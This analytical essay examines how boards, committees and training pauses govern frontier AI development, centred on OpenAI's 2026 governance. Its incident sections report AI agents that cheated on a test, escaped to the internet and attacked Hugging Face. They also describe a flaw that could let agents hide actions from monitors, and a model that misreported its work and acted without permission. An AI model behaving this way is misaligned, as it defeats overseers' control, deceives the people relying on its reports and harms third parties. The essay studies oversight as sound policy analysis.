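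This was a better test than a written checklist because it looked for flaws that nobody had thought of. But its standard was modest. OpenAI reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a difficult route may still exist. A company that uses its own models to look for flaws also has to trust those models to report everything they find.

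Outsiders also could not check the result before training resumed. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that they had not verified the fixes.

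OpenAI's announcements in August and September do not name the person or body that ordered the first pause or approved the restart. The company says only that its remedies went through its usual safety governance, which includes its advisory group and the board's committee. News reports on the second pause also attribute the decision only to OpenAI. As publicly described, neither pause met a rule that work stops until a named decider allows it to continue.

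*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents it had disclosed in late July. Six months earlier, it had dropped its written pledge to pause. A company without a firm promise may therefore still stop, but Anthropic did so only after the incidents, when a gate is least useful.

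### Which stages the written policies cover

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for Critical models while they are still in development. When OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, it said that its protections against a model acting on its own initiative had to cover internal development as well as release.

The Frontier Governance Framework mostly starts later. OpenAI applies its risk assessments to models it has released and, "in some cases", to models used internally, for "risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". Under the framework, OpenAI can approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, the only stated consequence is that OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added safeguards.

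OpenAI's two documents also differ on how much harm counts. The Frontier Governance Framework includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion, which is far less than the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. The Frontier Governance Framework therefore covers smaller disasters, but mainly after release, while the Preparedness Framework also applies during development but covers only the largest ones.

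It is unclear whether either document would have held back the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misbehaviour by a model that is High in cybersecurity when the company uses it internally on a large scale. Whether the research model's use was large-scale is debatable, because only a few employees used it, but it was one of several models behind tens of thousands of agents. The number of employees with access is a poor measure of use when a system can run thousands of copies of itself.

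Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework extended safety case reviews beyond external launches to also cover large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds in machine-learning research. This is close to a gate on internal use, but it covers only one group of abilities and raises the same question about what "large-scale" means.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, once a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 relies more on periodic risk reports. These can cover a model that staff already use, but staff don't have to wait for a report before using the next model.

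OpenAI's newer proposals would close part of the gap. The stage reviews it described in November begin only when a model leaves the research stage, so they would not have covered the Hugging Face agents, which were in that stage. In September, OpenAI proposed safety cases before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would cover the research stage if the company adopts the proposal as a rule.

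### The argument over internal use

Researchers had already argued for earlier gates. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) argues that the most capable systems may spend a long time inside the companies that build them, where few rules apply. One risk it describes arises when a company uses a model to automate its own research. If the model has goals that nobody intended, it could pass them on to its successors or weaken the company's controls, and the research might move too fast for people to notice.

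They also worry that if a developer's AI did research much faster than people, the developer might gain great economic or political power without releasing anything, so its rivals and government would have no warning. The paper recommends extending frontier safety policies to internal use, limiting who in the company may use the most capable models and for what, and sharing some information with governments. METR made a related argument the same year in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*.

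The Hugging Face incident supports the claim that a model can do serious harm before release, but it is weak evidence for these scenarios. The agents were cheating on a test, not trying to shape their successors, and the incident did not speed up OpenAI's research. Someone could accept everything in the incident reports and still doubt that models will pursue long-term goals.

The main objection to these proposals is that gates on internal use would also slow safety research. Researchers need the newest models to study how they misbehave and, increasingly, to carry out the research itself. After the break-in, METR had about 1,300 long transcripts to read and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. The investigation would have taken longer if METR had been waiting for approval to use capable models. OpenAI's August pause delayed safety research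 on a larger scale. Many workloads involving Astra stayed on hold until staff had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so some of that work had been on hold too.

Exempting safety research from the gate because the researchers have good intentions would have let through the test that led to the break-in. OpenAI was measuring how dangerous its models were so that it could choose the right safeguards, and it had turned some protections off for that purpose.

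Setting conditions on the research environment would be more sensible. Larkfield could allow any research, including safety research, without a board vote if it ran on sealed systems with monitoring that the researchers could not switch off. Anything that needed internet access or weaker monitoring would require approval. This would also ease the problem with training gates, because the directors would need to know whether an outside team had tried to break out of the environment and what it had found, rather than predict what a model could do. Safety researchers would lose some speed but would rarely have to wait for a vote.

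The sealed systems and their monitoring would still cost money. A model that kept trying to escape might also succeed, so this arrangement reduces the need for a vote before each training run, but the largest runs would still need one.

### What would show that an earlier gate is worth its cost

When approval should come depends on how much of the danger arises before release. Suppose a review would delay each of Larkfield's large training runs by two weeks. At the rate in the earlier example, each delay would cost about $0.3 billion, compared with an expected loss of $5.5 billion from a disaster.

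If all of that risk arose during training, the review would be worth its cost if it prevented just over one disaster in 18. If only a tenth of the risk arose there, the review would have to prevent more than half of the disasters that began in training. If the share were a hundredth, even a perfect review would cost more than it saved. Two directors who agree about everything else could therefore disagree about the gate because they disagree about whether the danger starts before customers use the system.

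Incident records could help them. Several of the best-documented cases of 2026 began in training or testing, including OpenAI's two escapes and the breaches Anthropic found in its own evaluations, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* mentions. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These cases make it harder to believe that nearly all the danger comes after release. But companies have looked much harder at their own research systems since July, so the number of such cases partly reflects where they looked. None of the cases came close to the disaster in Larkfield's calculation.

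The directors would also want to know whether problems develop gradually. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants independent investigators to answer several questions after incidents like this one, including whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies address the cause. If bad behaviour builds up over a run, as OpenAI's review suggests, a check halfway through could catch it while the team can still change course. If it appears suddenly, a check might find nothing, and the company would have to depend on containment from the start.

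Past decisions would provide better evidence than forecasts. Larkfield could give reviewers only the information that staff had on 27 June or 7 July and ask whether they would have stopped the work. If most would have let it continue, the company would do better to improve its monitoring before adding another vote. If outside reviewers would have stopped it but the company's own staff would not, that would be a reason to change who decides.

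The companies could also publish the costs and delays that their pauses cause. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for the delay and did not separate the safety work from the rest. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the two-week pause was a large setback, or whether it set back safety research more than product development.

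## Does a board's power to approve or block change what a company does?

A board vote is worth the delay only if it sometimes changes the outcome. OpenAI has the longest public record of how board power affects a company's decisions, because its directors have had power over its managers since before ChatGPT existed. Much of that record comes from a lawsuit whose witnesses had reputations to defend.

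### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, needed a fourth vote, and Sutskever supplied it. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also expected to sell shares in a deal that his dismissal had put in doubt. Altman was chief executive again within five days, and of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

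Both sides testified about the dispute in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, claimed that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. McCauley said in video testimony, reported by Courthouse News, that the directors lacked "a high degree of confidence that we were informed". She thought this mattered more as the technology advanced, because the stakes would rise. She also blamed Altman for a "culture of lying" that had spread to other leaders.

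OpenAI's managers said at the time that Altman's dismissal was caused by a "breakdown in communication" and not "malfeasance", according to an internal memo that The Information obtained. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that WilmerHale, a law firm the new directors had hired, had similarly attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than concerns about product safety, and had found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full review. At the trial Altman called himself an honest and trustworthy businessperson (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). When Musk's lawyer put it to him that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

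KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict concerned Musk's claims about the charity, so it doesn't settle whether Altman had kept the directors properly informed.

A board that would lose a fight over a popular chief executive might still be able to restrain that executive by refusing to release a model. In 2023, the directors used the most drastic power they had and explained themselves in a few vague sentences, while the employees had jobs and money at stake. If the board had refused to release one model, the staff would have missed a launch date. The 2023 board never tested whether it could block a release, because it was not voting on a model.

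### What the directors had not heard

Several of the complaints about Altman concerned releases. Shivon Zilis, a director when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" that nobody had told the directors beforehand, according to Field and Lopatto (2026). Zilis is an executive at one of Musk's companies and was testifying in his case, but Toner, who has no such tie, had said in 2024 that the board learned of the release from Twitter. ChatGPT was a chat interface to a model much like ones OpenAI already sold, and the company called it a research preview, so its managers may not have thought it needed the board's attention.

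A second complaint concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched shortly before the dismissal. McCauley testified that Altman had misrepresented the legal department's position on the launch. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had skipped a safety review and wrongly told colleagues that none was necessary. He asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit law, to assume that this was true. On that assumption, Piedmont Exedra reports, Schizer said that a board cannot accept such conduct from a chief executive.

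GPT-4's early use in India is the closest thing in this history to a failed approval gate. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a Deployment Safety Board, a panel from the two companies rather than a board of directors, to review powerful models before release. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into Bing in India before the panel reviewed it. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Microsoft denied in 2024 that its tests in India had used GPT-4. It later acknowledged that some had mixed in results from an early version, and that the panel had not reviewed them beforehand.

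OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than the approach of Musk's company, xAI. She may well be right, but that has no bearing on whether a release really needed the panel's approval.

The panel formally had the strongest kind of power, since nothing was supposed to go ahead without its approval. But the model was already on Microsoft's computers, and the people running the tests could start without asking. Such a rule works only if something enforces it. Larkfield could set up its servers so that they cannot run a new model for customers until the board's secretary enters a code. If a partner has its own copy, Larkfield also needs a contract that forbids the partner to use it without the same approval, and a way to find out if the partner breaks it.

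### What the 2025 agreements give the committee

OpenAI's present arrangement is more specific than the one it had in 2023, largely because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted. Both published their conditions for allowing the October 2025 restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement that neither side can end alone, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute about it. Delaware set its conditions in a decision not to object, which its Department of Justice summarised in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

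Paragraph 9 of the Californian agreement requires OpenAI to sign a contract giving its Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. Under paragraph 11, the committee can require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This power matters because a model can misbehave in ways that no threshold covers, as Astra's test results showed.

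If the committee is slow or divided, a model stays unreleased only if its release requires the committee's approval. The agreement defines the approval right only as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and OpenAI has not described that practice or published the contract. InfoCom, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which predates the agreement, still gives the decision to the company's leadership. Both accounts are probably partly right, and the leadership decides to release a model only after the committee has reviewed it.

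On safety and security issues, the agreements also require the company's directors to consider only its mission, "and may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Directors of ordinary companies have much less freedom to set aside stockholders' financial interests. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told ABC News that Twitter's directors could not have turned down Musk's offer in 2022 merely because they thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. The offer was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company that refusing it would have breached their duties.

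A mission-only rule still leaves a lot to the directors' judgement. In the earlier example, Larkfield's directors compared a delay costing $2 billion with an expected loss of $5.5 billion. Under OpenAI's rule, they would have to ignore the $2 billion. If nothing else counted against waiting, they should then wait for almost any reason, because even a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion-dollar disaster has an expected cost of $1 million. But OpenAI's mission is for AGI to benefit everybody, so directors may also count the patients who would wait longer for a new medicine, or the danger that a less careful rival would take the lead. A manager who wants to launch can make the same commercial case in those terms, and the directors have to notice when that happens.

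The rule also applies only to "safety and security issues". Suppose Larkfield's managers want to launch a month early to beat a competitor, which leaves less time for testing. The directors may weigh the stockholders' profits only if they treat this as a commercial matter rather than a safety matter. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it distinguishes the two.

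The agreements address the 2023 complaint by giving the committee's chair the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and to receive everything the directors receive. This access is useful only if managers include bad news in what they send the board. It would not have helped much in 2022, because the directors themselves had received nothing about ChatGPT.

### How often the committee has used its powers

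In October 2025, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control over OpenAI "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). Seven months later, Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, provided some evidence when he testified in Musk's case that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said it had also often asked for more information or data before its final review, and that some of those requests had delayed a model. He said there had been no pushback.

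Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that a board committee has changed what a large AI developer does. He was under oath, and OpenAI's opponents could have challenged him with internal documents. His phrase "final review" also suggests that the committee routinely reviews models.

The evidence is still thin. He did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted, and the committee has existed since 2024, so either delay could predate the agreements. In July 2025, OpenAI did postpone an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download), its first in years. Altman announced the postponement himself and said the company needed more time for safety tests (Phillips, *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*). The committee may have asked for the delay, or Altman may have decided alone.

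The absence of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or equally that the committee asks only for delays they would have accepted anyway. Kolter's testimony would be as consistent with a one-week delay that the engineers also wanted as with a two-month delay that they had fought.

### The critics' case

Not For Private Gain accepts that Kolter's testimony is encouraging, but argues that the nonprofit may be exercising much less oversight than the agreements intended. Campaigners who opposed the restructuring wrote it using public information, so some of its points concern what OpenAI has not disclosed rather than what it has failed to do.

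The two boards overlap. The Californian agreement gave OpenAI a year to have a second director, besides Kolter, who sits only on the nonprofit's board. In July 2026 OpenAI instead appointed two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are OpenAI customers. Paul Christiano was appointed to the nonprofit's board in September, about six weeks before the deadline.

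*OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics a year after the restructuring, concedes that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, but only barely. California's text requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit) to serve only on the nonprofit's board. This could be read more strictly, to mean that someone already on both boards had to give up the company seat. Delaware's version requires only that the nonprofit have two directors who don't sit on the company's board. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. For the full nonprofit board to overrule the company, the two independent directors would need four of those nine to vote against a decision made while they were overseeing the company.

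*OpenAI Report Card* also alleges conflicts of interest. It lists a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares, and notes that Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs a company that partners with OpenAI. These ties don't prove that anyone voted wrongly, but under the mission-only rule, several directors must disregard their own financial interests as well as the stockholders'.

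The committee's members are part-time, so its staffing is also a problem. Lopatto and Field (2026) report Kolter's testimony that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but those people work for the company that the committee oversees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help with oversight, although the nonprofit has hired people to make grants. When a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he described it as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

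If the committee lacks staff, it would be hard to blame OpenAI's managers. Under the California agreement, the company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement. So either the committee has help that nobody has disclosed, or the nonprofit's board has not insisted on any.

The last point is the most serious. In September, Not For Private Gain could not tell whether the committee knew about the warning signs that preceded the Hugging Face break-in, or what it did if it knew. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, which is different from overseeing the tests. The agreements cover the company's practices in "model development and deployment", so the committee had the authority to ask about the tests in June, but its power to halt releases would not have stopped them.

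In OpenAI's favour, Christiano wrote on joining the committee that he was encouraged by how seriously its other members, the rest of the board and the leadership took these risks. He himself put the chance of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and he did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. But when he wrote this, he had not yet seen the committee make many decisions.

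OpenAI could answer most of these points in the public report on its mission that the agreements require at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December. By then Bonta, whose office had signed the Californian agreement a year earlier, was suing the company. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous. The newspaper says the suit relies on laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices. If it relies only on those laws, no court has yet tested the promises in the agreement.

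### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The launch had been weeks or even days away. InfoCom calls this a rare case of a big developer abandoning a release over safety.

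GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at finishing demanding tasks without help, and less inclined to give up when it met an obstacle, a fault OpenAI calls laziness. But it did worse on two kinds of alignment test. It was not always truthful about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with work without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might have been unsafe.

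Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, presented this as a trade-off, since a model that keeps asking permission gets less done. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users (Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). OpenAI has not said where the bar is, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra missed it narrowly, as "didn't quite" implies, or whether an earlier model would have passed.

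News reports, including *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), attribute the decision to OpenAI and do not mention the board or its committee. Paragraph 11 of the Californian agreement seems meant for this kind of case, in which a model is below the capability thresholds or has adequate safeguards but still should not be released. The committee could have demanded the decision. Managers could also have dropped the model before it reached the committee, because they disliked the results or expected the committee to. Kolter's testimony makes the last possibility plausible, since managers who know that the committee sends models back have a reason not to submit a weak one.

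If the managers acted alone, the case counts against the argument that only directors will accept a lost launch. But the sacrifice was fairly small, because OpenAI had added two other models to the GPT-6 line the week before and promised more soon, and it has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. The training pause in September was probably a bigger sacrifice. OpenAI wrote on 30 November that the pause came at "a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Both decisions also followed a summer of break-ins, while officials and reporters were watching.

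Toner, who lost her board seat in the events of 2023, praised OpenAI's earlier pause in August. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that pacing means developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. The same article lists safety leaders who had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, who previously held Jain's post. Restraint that depends on particular managers can end when they leave. A written right of approval would remain in place, though it would not guarantee that directors used it well.

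### Decisions at other companies

The clearest cases in 2026 of anyone overruling an AI developer involved the US government. OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request and first shared it with a small group of customers the government had approved (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). The company was reportedly unhappy about this but expected it to be temporary.

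In June, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners, the administration ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including some of its own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody, according to Sherwood News. Anthropic had limited an earlier model, Mythos, to about 50 companies because of its hacking ability. When it wanted to admit 120, the White House objected (Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*).

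Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos is the nearest parallel to the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, and these reports don't attribute that decision to its directors either. The government's interventions are much easier to assess than anything a board has done, because each has an approximate date, a known decider and a visible effect on customers. The government is not necessarily a better judge of readiness, though, since an order based on nationality addresses national security and doesn't show whether the model's safeguards were good enough.

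Google DeepMind and Meta are harder to compare, because their directors' part in safety decisions is less documented and the companies are structured differently. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the mission statements of three developers. Google DeepMind's promise to "benefit humanity" comes from its website, while Anthropic's is in its certificate of incorporation, and Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to weigh it. Google DeepMind is also part of Alphabet, whose directors are responsible for a search engine and an advertising business as well. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chair, and he controls a majority of the stockholders' votes. Meta's directors could refuse to approve a model, but he could replace them at the next election.

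### What companies would have to publish

Most of this uncertainty exists because outsiders can't see the ordinary records that boards already keep. Suppose Larkfield's rules required a board vote on every major release, and it published the following log at the end of the year.

| Model | Planned release | Papers reached directors | Board's decision | Actual release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 March | 8 February | Approved, 8–0 | 1 March |
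| B | 1 June | 10 May | Sent back for a second outside test, 5–3 | 20 July |
| C | 1 September | 30 August | Approved, 8–0 | 1 September |
| D | 1 December | None | Managers withdrew the model before a vote | None |

Model B is the strongest evidence that the board's vote matters, because it launched seven weeks after the date managers had planned. The split vote also suggests that the directors debated the decision. Model C is evidence against this, because its papers arrived two days before the launch and left the directors little chance to do anything except agree. Model A is uninformative on its own, since a careful board and a careless one would both approve a good model.

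A run of approvals is also weaker evidence of laziness than it looks. A conscientious board that sends back one model in ten still has about a 35 per cent chance of approving ten in a row (0.9¹⁰). Outsiders can learn more from the dates, and sooner, because drawing a conclusion from refusals alone would take years, and by then the directors would probably have changed.

Model D resembles GPT-6.1 Astra. To interpret it, outsiders would need to know what the managers recommended before they heard the directors' views, and whether any director had objected informally. Larkfield could have its managers file a dated recommendation with every set of test results. It would then be clear when the board had blocked a release the managers recommended or pushed for one they opposed.

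Companies can reasonably keep some of this secret, because attackers might learn which flaw to look for from a detailed reason for refusing a model. But dates, votes and the number of times the directors overruled a recommendation do not help attackers, and a company that feared helping competitors could publish them six months late. Directors might speak less freely if their individual votes were public, which is a fair reason to leave out their names but not to withhold the totals.

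Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI's annual report to disclose when and how the committee has halted or delayed a release, how staff told the committee about each safety incident, and how the committee responded. Christiano writes that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that would justify these disclosures.

Getting this evidence doesn't depend entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. The company had to give California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, the contract that defines the committee's approval right, so his office should already know whether OpenAI can release a model if the committee does nothing. His lawsuit may also let him demand the committee's papers from May to July 2026, which would show whether anyone told its members, while there was still time to stop the tests, that agents were getting onto the internet.
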